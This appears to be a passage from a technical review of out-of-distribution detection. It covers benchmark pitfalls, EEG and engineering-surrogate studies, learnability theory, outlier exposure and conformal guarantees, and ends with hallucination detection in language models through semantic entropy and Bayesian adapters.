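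However, a list of eight scores is more likely to include a good one than a single choice is. On near-OOD data, the shortfall in AUGRC was 2.08 for CTM, 1.46 for a random list of eight and 0.93 for the predictor's list. More than half of the improvement over CTM therefore came from listing eight scores instead of choosing one, and a developer would still have to choose one from the list. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the predictor's list did about as well as a random one.

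### What distorts the results

Some benchmark results are misleading because the OOD test set includes images of ID classes. If 10% of its images show ID classes, a perfect detector would separate these from the real ID images no better than chance, so its AUROC would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 and its FPR95 would be 9.5%. A detector that only recognised the OOD set's camera or image format could get a perfect score by rejecting every image in the set, including those of familiar objects.

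The 5,879 images in NINCO were inspected by hand to exclude ID objects, and ImageNet-OOD is also meant to be a clean test of new classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from the scene collection Places365 because they overlapped with CIFAR classes.

Tuning on OOD data can also inflate results, as it may have done in the original ODIN experiments. Zhang and colleagues tuned on separate OOD images from classes that don't appear in the tests. This is fairer, but for the CIFAR benchmarks those images still come from TinyImageNet, which is also a near-OOD test set, so tuning still provides some information about the style of the novel images. A more serious flaw in the first version of OpenOOD was that, for methods that train on OOD examples, some training classes overlapped with the test classes. This turned part of the task into ordinary classification.

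Many pairs of datasets also mix semantic and covariate shift. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in subject, colour and sharpness, so a high AUROC doesn't show which difference the detector responded to. Resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scenes, have obvious artefacts that make them easy to detect. Liang and colleagues used both in their ODIN paper, but Zhang and colleagues exclude them because of these artefacts. The 2025 comparison still includes resized LSUN, which may favour scores that respond to artefacts. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 isolate semantic shift better because both come from the same larger collection of images.

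Zhang and colleagues tested the two shifts separately by adding distorted, redrawn and newly collected images of familiar classes to ImageNet's ID test set. A good detector should accept these images and still reject new classes. The near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points, and that of the softmax score fell from 0.760 to 0.608, so the detectors were rejecting many familiar objects because they looked unusual. However, the classifier's accuracy was only 54% on this larger ID set, compared with 76% on ordinary ImageNet images, so some of the rejections that lowered the AUROC would have prevented wrong answers.

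Pretraining can also inflate results if it covered the "unseen" classes. SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD both take their classes from ImageNet-21K, so they can overrate networks pretrained on that collection. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2 beat a network of the same type trained only on ImageNet in every OOD test, but the benchmark cannot show how much of this advantage came from having seen similar objects.

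### Brain recordings

Results on other kinds of data can differ greatly from those on photographs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* tested detectors on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers used two clinical datasets with more than 1,000 participants each. They trained a classifier to detect abnormal recordings or diagnose dementia, and a continuous flow to model the recordings without labels.

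The OOD data were normal test recordings altered in ways that could happen in a hospital, such as using the wrong sampling rate or plugging electrodes into the wrong channels. The table gives AUROCs for the strongest version of each change in the collection of normal and abnormal recordings. For re-referencing, which changes the baseline for measuring each voltage, it gives the result for the "bipolar" scheme. DoSE and the noise test, which is the method from *The Signal in the Noise*, use the same flow as the plain likelihood.

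| Change | Softmax score | Energy | Mahalanobis | Likelihood | DoSE | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling rate | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.654 | 0.143 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| Shuffled channels | 0.526 | 0.391 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Re-referencing | 0.752 | 0.621 | 0.786 | 0.940 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| Slow waves removed | 0.446 | 0.684 | 0.285 | 0.367 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| Fast waves removed | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.016 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

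The classifier's confidence was often no better than chance at detecting the changes. Plain likelihood failed when the change made recordings smoother, just as it fails on simple images. The noise test did best on all five changes, but the researchers who ran the comparison had also developed it. Mild changes were harder to detect, and the noise test's AUROC was only 0.604 when they removed just the slowest waves.

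These results conflict with OpenOOD, where the softmax score reaches 0.907 on far OOD for CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest two reasons, which are that benchmark leaderboards often allow training on OOD data and that benchmark tests mostly use new classes. Training on OOD data can't explain the softmax score's result, because the score has no settings to tune and OpenOOD applied it to an ordinary classifier. The kind of shift is a better explanation, since the changes to the EEG recordings introduced no new classes and were therefore covariate shifts. These shifts were still worth detecting, because the wrong sampling rate reduced the classifier's accuracy from 80.5% to about 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

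The softmax score was still useful for finding doubtful predictions on normal recordings, so the researchers combined it with the noise test and accepted a prediction only if the recording passed both. They set the noise test to reject about 1% of normal recordings, and the softmax check to reject predictions with less than a 60% estimated chance of being right. The last two columns show results on an equal mix of normal recordings and recordings with the wrong sampling rate.

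| Checks used | Normal: accepted | Normal: accuracy | Mixed: accepted | Mixed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Softmax score | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Noise test | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The combination works because the two checks catch different problems. The noise test removed nearly all the altered recordings, and the softmax score removed ambiguous normal ones. ViM and the sum of the Mahalanobis and softmax scores also combine detectors, but both parts of each score come from the same classifier, so they are more likely to miss the same inputs.

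In medical imaging, the best method also seems to depend on the task. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one benchmark that covers failures in general, including errors on familiar images, and in which no method beat the softmax score across all causes of failure. They also cite OpenMIBOOD, which focuses on OOD detection and in which feature-based scores did best.

### Engineering simulations

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles and Bayesian methods, which are missing from OpenOOD's main results. A neural surrogate is a network that predicts the result of a slow physics simulation, such as the air pressure on a car's surface. An engineer could use its uncertainty to decide which designs still need the full simulation.

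One study compared an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout and a Gaussian process that replaces the network's last layer. It trained all three on fastback cars and tested whether uncertainty was higher for notchbacks, whose rear end is fairly similar, and estate cars, whose rear end is more distinct. In another test, a surrogate model for airflow around a wing had to recognise wing angles outside its training range. The last row of the table gives the rank correlation between uncertainty and actual error at points on familiar cars.

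| Test | Gaussian process | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchbacks, AUROC | 0.452 | 0.451 | 0.562 |
| Estate cars, AUROC | 0.684 | 0.650 | 0.883 |
| New wing angles, AUROC | 0.914 | 0.773 | Not tested |
| Locating errors, correlation | 0.612 | 0.561 | 0.549 |

All three methods were close to chance on notchbacks, so near OOD was again harder than far OOD. The ensemble was clearly best at detecting estate cars but slightly worse than the other two at finding where the predictions were wrong.

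The methods ranked differently again on calibration. For the Gaussian process, Tangsali and colleagues added a learned estimate of the remaining error to the epistemic uncertainty. On familiar cars, the Gaussian process's 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time, compared with 68% for the ensemble and 51% for dropout. After rescaling on familiar cars, all three methods had close to 95% coverage on new fastbacks. On estate cars, the ensemble stayed closest, at 94.7%, while the Gaussian process fell to 91.1%.

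Rescaling can't help if uncertainty doesn't rise enough when errors do. On estate cars, the ensemble's pressure error was 35% larger than on fastbacks, but its uncertainty was only 11% larger. In a separate study of car crashes, the Gaussian process's errors were 3.5 times as large on the two hardest designs as on the other five, but its uncertainty was almost identical. All seven designs were within the range of the training data, so it failed to recognise difficult inputs rather than novel ones.

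### Which differences persist

The softmax score's success at catching errors on familiar data is one of the most consistent results. It holds for both kinds of network in the 2025 comparison, for EEG recordings, and for medical images in several studies. The score also succeeds at detecting new classes, but not at detecting changes in recording conditions.

Plain likelihood does poorly on smooth or simple inputs in both photographs and brain recordings. Other scores from the same density model, such as DoSE and the noise test, can avoid this problem, so it comes from the score rather than from density models in general. Ensembles have usually detected shifts better than dropout, for instance in medical segmentation and on estate cars, though neither method worked on notchbacks.

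The ranking of confidence scores and feature distances is much less stable, and a small change to a method can matter more than the family it belongs to. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on most of Tajwar and colleagues' pairs but came last of the seven scores on ImageNet. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 47 ImageNet networks, a version that normalises the features first was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, compared with 6% for the original.

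None of these comparisons tests all the families on the same data. OpenOOD's main results lack density models and ensembles, the EEG study has no ensembles, and the engineering study has no density models. The evidence that one family is better than another often comes from combining studies that used different data, networks and kinds of shift, all of which can change the ranking.

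## What must be assumed about unfamiliar inputs

Rankings of detectors change between benchmarks partly because no single score can work well for every kind of novelty. Training data show what normal inputs look like but not what else might arrive. Every detector therefore depends on some assumption about unfamiliar inputs, even if its designer never states it.

### Why every detector has blind spots

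A threshold divides all possible inputs into those the detector accepts and those it flags. Unless the detector flags everything, some OOD distribution lies entirely within the accepted region, so the detector misses all of it. For example, if the cat-and-dog classifier labels some foxes "dog" with 99% confidence, the detector may never flag a stream of such foxes. Using a different score or threshold changes the accepted region but doesn't remove it.

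Knowing the exact ID distribution isn't enough to detect every kind of OOD input. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for any score there is an OOD distribution on which it does no better than chance. The proof starts with the ID distribution P and constructs another distribution Q in which every score occurs exactly as often, but some inputs that share a score are more common than under P and others are rarer. At any threshold, the detector flags the same share of Q as of P, so its AUROC is 0.5. The proof requires that different inputs sometimes have the same score, which is hard to avoid when one number summarises a whole image.

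Suppose normal inputs are points from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, and the novelty score is −ln p(x), which increases with distance from the centre. Reflecting every point in the left half of the plane onto the right doesn't change its distance from the centre, so the score can't distinguish the new distribution from the original. Using the horizontal coordinate as the score would raise the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.75, but it would miss any change in the vertical coordinate.

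No score could do better than 0.75 here, because half of the normal points are also on the right. Zhang and colleagues show more generally that every detector makes some errors when the same input can come from either distribution. They think such overlap is unlikely in the usual benchmarks. Without overlap, the true ID density would separate ID from OOD inputs perfectly, because it is zero for every OOD input. But a developer has only a finite training set and must guess where the ID region ends.

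### When more training data are enough

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a larger training set can solve the problem. In their framework, the learning algorithm sees only labelled ID examples. It has to work for a whole family of possible situations, each with its own ID distribution and OOD distribution. If π is the share of OOD inputs in use, a detector's risk is

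R = (1 − π) R_in + π R_out,

where R_in and R_out are its average losses on ID and OOD inputs. Detection is learnable if the expected risk approaches the lowest that any available detector could achieve as the training set grows. The speed of this improvement must have a guaranteed minimum that holds for every situation in the family.

Because π is unknown, learning is possible only if one detector can come close to both the lowest possible R_in and the lowest possible R_out. Overlap usually prevents this. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, OOD inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 3, and each mistake has a loss of 1. Accepting everything between 1 and 2 misses half of the OOD inputs, while flagging everything in that range rejects half of the ID inputs. If 90% of inputs are OOD, flagging gives a risk of 0.05 and accepting gives 0.45. If only 10% are OOD, the two figures swap.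 The training data contain no information about π, so no number of ID examples can show which option has the lower risk.

Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that this can happen when the available detectors have a finite VC dimension, which is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the detectors can sort into "accept" and "flag" in every possible way. The theorem also requires that each input is flagged by at least one available detector and that there is no limit on how many inputs a detector may accept. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

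Digital images technically meet this condition, but this helps little in practice. A small colour image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so about 10^7,398 different images are possible. A detector that accepted only exact copies of its training images would succeed with enough of them, because they would include almost everything the ID distribution produces, but no real training set could be that large.

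Stronger assumptions give more useful results. One is that OOD inputs are spread out rather than concentrated in small regions that the detector wrongly accepts. Formally, an equal mix of ID and OOD inputs must have a density between 1/b and b relative to a fixed measure μ, which plays the role of volume. If the detector wrongly accepts a region A, at most a fraction 2bμ(A) of all OOD inputs fall in A and are missed. With b = 2 and μ(A) = 0.01, this bound is 4%. Under this assumption, detection is learnable if the set of available detectors includes a perfect one and has limited flexibility, and the total measure is finite.

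*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) finds similar limits when AUROC replaces risk, so the problem isn't just choosing a threshold. It also shows that far-OOD detection, where every OOD input is more than some distance τ from the ID region, is learnable under suitable conditions. Nearest-neighbour detection is one method that works here. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with ID inputs, and Fang and colleagues call it an open question whether they can be detected.

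### How much structure is enough

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more positive results by relaxing the requirement from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability means that a training-set size fixed in advance is enough for every distribution in the family. Non-uniform learnability allows the number of examples needed to depend on the distribution. The table summarises their results.

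| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of more than τ between ID and OOD regions | Possible | Possible if the ID region's size has a known limit |
| No overlap, and an ID or OOD density that changes gradually | Possible | Possible if the ID region's size has a known limit |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
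| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID distribution with a density | Possible | Impossible even if the region's size has a limit |

A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Two clusters with a gap between them don't form a convex region, so assuming convexity would be wrong for many datasets.

Garov and Chaudhuri's basic learner accepts an input only if it could not be OOD in any situation compatible with the training data. If ID and OOD inputs are more than τ apart, the learner accepts everything within τ of a training example, which is nearest-neighbour detection with k = 1. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the ID region.

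Covering that region can take an enormous number of examples. Suppose ID inputs are spread over a cube with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.1, so each training example covers a ball of radius 0.1. Covering the cube takes at least 32 examples in two dimensions but almost 4 billion in ten. Nearest-neighbour detectors work with far fewer images in hundreds of dimensions, presumably because the features of real images occupy only a small part of the space. The learner also needs to know τ and can't learn it from ID data.

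Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. No training-set size fixed in advance is enough if the assumptions permit every division of arbitrarily large sets of inputs into ID and OOD and don't restrict how probability is distributed within each part. If a learner has seen 100 of 1,000 such inputs, the other 900 could still be ID or OOD in any combination.

### The density that ID data leave out

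Li and colleagues express the missing information using Bayes' rule. The probability that an input x is OOD is

p(OOD | x) = π p(x | OOD) / p(x),

where p(x) is the density of all inputs in use, ID and OOD together. Because π is the same for every input, the ideal ranking depends on p(x | OOD)/p(x). ID data can help estimate how common x is among normal inputs, but they don't determine p(x | OOD).

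Suppose 1% of inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the in-distribution (ID) density at some input x is 0.001. If the OOD density there is 0.0001, the probability that x is OOD is about 0.1%. If the OOD density is 1, the probability is 91%. A detector based only on the ID distribution has to give x the same score in both cases.

Li and colleagues therefore consider detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained only on ID data fundamentally flawed, since neither its outputs nor its features measure this probability. They object to density models for a similar reason, and they don't expect better scores or larger models to remove the problem.

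One reply is that a useful detector only has to work on the shifts that occur in practice. It has to rank most of the inputs it receives in roughly the right order, which doesn't require calculating p(x | OOD)/p(x) exactly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, and because the methods face average cases rather than worst cases. Some worst cases are also artificial. In the mirrored Gaussian example, every point in the OOD distribution could equally well be a normal input, so few developers would want an alarm for any of them.

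The impossibility theorems don't make detection pointless. Large pretrained networks, for example, can separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 well without training on examples labelled as out-of-distribution. But developers often don't know in advance which shifts will occur, and good results on one kind of shift are weak evidence about another. The softmax score detects many new classes, but it was close to chance on brain recordings with shuffled channels. Detection can also fail on natural inputs, such as the ordinary photographs of dogs that Li and colleagues showed to a car-and-truck classifier.

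Their argument is therefore stronger against the claim that a detector works for OOD inputs in general than against a claim about a specified kind of shift, which a developer can test. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that comparing detectors is useful only after specifying which OOD distributions matter. Fang and colleagues recommend designing different algorithms for different scenarios rather than expecting a universal one.

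### Outlier exposure

A developer can supply the missing assumption by choosing examples of what novel inputs might look like. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a classifier to be confident on ID examples and unsure on a separate set of outliers. For K classes, the loss is

L = E_in[−ln p_y(x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σ ln p_k(x′)].

The first part is the usual classification loss, where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct label. The second part, weighted by λ, is lowest when the classifier gives every class a probability of 1/K for an outlier x′. With three classes, the second part is 2.40 before weighting if the output for an outlier is (0.936, 0.047, 0.017), and ln 3, or 1.10, if the probabilities are equal.

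A short calculation shows what this training aims for. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of ID examples and training outliers. For a given x, the output that minimises the expected loss is

p_k = w P(k | x) + (1 − w)/K, with w = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)),

where P(k | x) is the true probability of class k among ID inputs. With ten classes, λ = 0.5 and an input whose ID label is certain, the ideal confidence is 1 where there are no outliers. It falls to 0.70 where outliers are as dense as ID examples, and to 0.18 where they are twenty times as dense.

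The confidence now depends on a ratio of densities, much as Li and colleagues want, but the ratio uses the density of the training outliers instead of the density of the OOD inputs that will arrive after training. The confidence also still depends on uncertainty about which known label is correct. Where there are neither ID examples nor outliers, the loss doesn't constrain the output.

Li and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using a photograph collection called TIN-597 as the outliers and λ = 0.5. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their semantic-shift datasets, which included CIFAR-100, house numbers, textures and scenes. It didn't help with MNIST's handwritten digits, probably because they look so different from the outlier photographs.

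Outlier exposure also made the classifier worse at recognising familiar objects under covariate shift. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on two other photograph collections with the same classes and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and snow. Averaged over three training runs, it cut accuracy by over 10% across these datasets. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell too. Tamang and colleagues argue that a model should minimise its risk under covariate shift and semantic shift together, but here improving one worsened the other.

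In the ideal output, the term (1 − w)/K adds the same amount to every class, so it doesn't change the most probable class or require this loss of accuracy. But if a blurred dog resembles the outliers more than the ID examples, w is close to zero and the classes have almost equal probabilities, so small errors in a real network could change the answer. A developer could use a separate, ordinary network for classification, but the detector might still reject the blurred dog first. Li and colleagues' experiment used only one outlier set and one value of λ, so the size of the loss may differ elsewhere.

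### An extra class for anything else

Another option is to add an "anything else" class to the classifier and train it on outliers. An ideal classifier would then output the probability that an input came from the outlier set. This would answer the question that Li and colleagues pose if the outliers represent the novelties that arrive. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) describes this requirement as prohibitive because a model would have to be much more complex to capture the diversity of such a class.

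To illustrate the problem, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. When tested on the other 96 classes, it detected bottles and cans well, since these are similar to cups, but did not reliably detect hamsters and mice, since these are more like porcupines.

With only two kinds of outlier, the network had little chance to learn a general idea of "anything else". The experiment doesn't show how much hundreds of classes would help. However, even a broader collection has to resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network will receive. Li and colleagues consider that requirement unrealistic in settings such as autonomous driving, where each novelty may be different.

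### Synthetic outliers

When real outliers are unavailable, a developer can generate them from ID data. Lu and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

- VOS creates outliers in feature space, from regions where the model of ID features assigns low likelihood.
- NPOS also works near the edge of the ID data but doesn't assume that features follow a particular distribution.
- SHIFT uses CLIP and an image generator to replace the familiar object in a photograph with something else that suits the surroundings.

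Training on outliers near the edge of the ID data can give a detector a tighter boundary, which may help it detect near OOD inputs. But methods that generate these outliers in feature space are still limited by feature collapse. If dogs and cats have the same features, an outlier generated outside the cat region won't represent a dog. Generating whole images avoids this limit, but according to Lu and colleagues, keeping image quality high is still difficult.

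A simpler approach is to alter ID inputs directly, for example by adding noise, as is done to train some autoencoders. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that density-model methods trained on such altered inputs fail for certain OOD datasets. They proposed a score that doesn't use outliers. It therefore doesn't depend on one particular set of altered images, but it still requires some assumption about novelty.

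### Text labels for unseen classes

Vision-language models let a developer describe possible novelties in words. CLIP turns an image and a text into vectors and measures how similar they are. A detector can use it to compare an image with the names of the in-distribution classes and the names of other classes. The total probability the detector assigns to the other names can serve as the novelty score.

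Suppose a picture of a fox has a similarity of 0.20 to "cat", 0.25 to "dog" and 0.30 to "fox". CLIP-based classifiers typically multiply similarities by about 100 before applying softmax. If the only labels are "cat" and "dog", the model gives "dog" a probability of 99.3%. If the developer adds "fox", "fox" gets 99.3% and "dog" falls to 0.7%, so the detector can flag the picture.

This doesn't require example images of foxes, but the list must include a name that fits the novel image better than the ID names do. A longer list covers more possibilities, but a name that also fits familiar images can cause false alarms. Adding "puppy", for instance, could make the detector flag ordinary dogs. Some novelties, such as an unusual fault in a medical scanner, are also hard to describe in words.

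Lu and colleagues treat detectors based on large pretrained models as a separate category, partly because the definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) is changing for such models. These detectors identify images outside the developer's list of classes, but those images may be familiar to the pretrained model.

### Guarantees about false alarms

A developer can limit false alarms without assuming anything about OOD inputs. Conformal p-values do this by comparing a new input's novelty score with the scores of n ID inputs that the developer has set aside for calibration. The p-value is

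p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 9 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input, its p-value is (1 + 9)/1,000 = 0.01. A detector that flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less will, on average, raise false alarms on at most 5% of in-distribution inputs.

This guarantee requires a new ID input to be exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely. The new input is then equally likely to have the highest score, the second highest, and so on. The detector flags it only if at most 49 calibration inputs score at least as high, which puts it in the top 50 of the 1,000. This happens with a probability of 5%, or less if some scores are tied.

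The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration inputs and no ties, the rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. With 19 inputs, the smallest number that allows a p-value of 0.05, the standard deviation is about 4.8 points.

Exchangeability can easily fail. A detector often gives lower scores to its training images than to new images of the same kind, so calibrating it on training images would cause too many false alarms. The same could happen if a hospital calibrates a detector on scans from one machine and then uses it on scans from another. The new scans don't come from the calibration distribution, even if they show nothing medically unusual.

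A p-value of 0.01 means that at most 1% of in-distribution inputs would have a p-value that low, not that the input has a 1% chance of being in-distribution. That chance also depends on how common novel inputs are, so when they are rare, most alarms can still be false.

The guarantee holds for any score, however poor. If the score is a random number, the detector flags 5% of both ID and OOD inputs. A worse score might give every fox a lower value than most dogs, and the detector would miss all the foxes while still meeting its limit on false alarms. To limit missed OOD inputs in the same way, a developer would need a calibration set of OOD examples, and the guarantee would cover only new inputs exchangeable with those examples.

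## Uncertainty in language models

A conformal detector needs calibration inputs from the ID distribution, but that distribution is hard to identify for a large language model. The model learns from a vast amount of text, and its developer usually discloses little about the contents, so users can't check whether a question resembles the training text. A language model also writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can phrase the same answer in many ways, whereas a classifier, such as the model in Li and colleagues' language-inference test, picks from a fixed list of classes.

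A cat-and-dog classifier has no correct output for a fox, but a language model can write "fox" or "I don't know". Often it instead writes a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

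A question's novelty is a poor predictor of whether a language model will hallucinate. A question about an obscure person's birthday looks like many others in the training text, while a sum that nobody has written down may be easy. Kalai and colleagues count unfamiliar questions among the causes of error, such as "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which is probably rare in training text. But they also list facts missing from the data and models poorly suited to the task. Much of the research on language models therefore tries to detect wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. In that research, AUROC means the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one.

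### Token probabilities and stated confidence

For a question x and an answer y made up of T tokens, the model's probability for the whole answer is

p(y | x) = Π p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

Long answers get low probabilities because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token gets 0.35, which is less than a one-token answer with 0.6. Taking the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, corrects for length and gives 0.9 for the first answer and 0.6 for the second.

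Differences in wording are harder to correct for. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% and "France's capital is Paris" 20%. The entropy over these strings is 1.03 nats, even though the model always gives the same answer.

A user can also ask the model how confident it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. Stated confidence is available for almost any task, and it requires only the model's text, which is often all that people and programs can see. But it depends on how the user phrases the request. If it is poorly calibrated, the model may lack a reliable internal signal or may fail to put that signal into words.

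### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the wording problem by measuring entropy over meanings. They aimed to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, a model sometimes named the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. Their test works as follows:

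1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller model built for this purpose.
3. Compute −Σ q_g ln q_g, where q_g is the share of answers in group g.

If the ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats. It ranges from 0 when all ten agree to ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ. The standard version weights each answer by its probability, but the version used here, which counts the share of answers in each group, performed similarly and needs only the text of the answers.

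Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic, with six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. P(True), which shows the model its own answer alongside alternatives and uses the probability the model gives to the word "True", scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687, and it got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

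To detect false claims in longer texts, one study split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and compared new answers to those questions with the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

The grouping step can go wrong. In one example, some answers gave the exact date of a television launch and others only the year, so the method put them in different groups and reported a confabulation.

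### Agreement on wrong answers

A language model's sampled answers can all agree and still be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy doesn't help with consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training text. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five sampled answers share the same wrong meaning, so the semantic entropy is zero. The paper adds that language models are very good at repeating a wrong answer. An ensemble of classifiers fails in the same way when every member labels a dog as a cat.

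*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) shows how often this happens with more recent models. Kalai and colleagues put the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark to four leading models of late 2025. They then added a simple consistency check, in which each model answered twice and declined to answer if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The percentages below follow from the published scores.

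| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and one third for Claude Opus 4.5. Of the remaining answers, about 13% were wrong for Gemini 3 Pro, 25% for GPT-5, 29% for Grok 4 and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these errors may have passed because two samples happened to match, not because the model gives that answer consistently. For example, if ten sampled answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1, two new samples would agree 46% of the time, so ten samples should catch more errors than two.

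### Variety and ambiguity

Semantic entropy can also be high when a question has several correct answers, even if the model is not uncertain. If a model is asked ten times to name a French river and gives five different rivers twice each, the semantic entropy is 1.61 nats, although every answer is correct. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) criticises the measure for conflating diversity with uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found the effect in Gemma-3-12b-Instruct, where correct answers had higher uncertainty scores when questions had several valid answers, which made them harder to tell from wrong ones. Classifier confidence scores have a similar flaw, because doubt between two known labels can look like novelty.

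Ambiguous questions cause the opposite error, uncertainty scores that are too low. "Who won the championship in 2024?" doesn't name a sport, so the right response is to ask which one. *Why Don't You Know?* reports that models hardly ever asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. In some models, stated confidence detected the ambiguity better than these scores did. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes listing the plausible interpretations of a question and measuring uncertainty over those, without generating any answers.

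Researchers also disagree about which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. *Semantic Energy* calls it aleatoric, while *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, which is about epistemic uncertainty, discusses it as a leading measure. The usual decomposition can't settle this, because it measures epistemic uncertainty by how much several models disagree, and semantic entropy samples from only one. With a single model, this disagreement (the mutual information) is zero, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. But if a model gives a different birthday for the same person each time, its uncertainty is at least partly epistemic, because learning the correct date would reduce it.

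### Bayesian adapters

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty in the usual way takes several plausible models, and training several large language models from scratch would be extremely expensive. Researchers instead vary a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a trained weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a correction BA, so that the layer computes

z = W₀h + BAh.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With B of size 4,096 × 8 and A of size 8 × 4,096, the correction has only 65,536 weights.

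*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applies a Laplace approximation to these adapter weights after ordinary fine-tuning. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, describes how uncertainty about the weights leads to uncertainty about the outputs. If the adapter weights have covariance Σ, the outputs for an input x have covariance JΣJᵀ, where J describes how much each output changes with each adapter weight. For example, if a single weight has a variance of 0.01 and raising it by 1 would raise a logit by 5, the logit's variance is 25 × 0.01 = 0.25.

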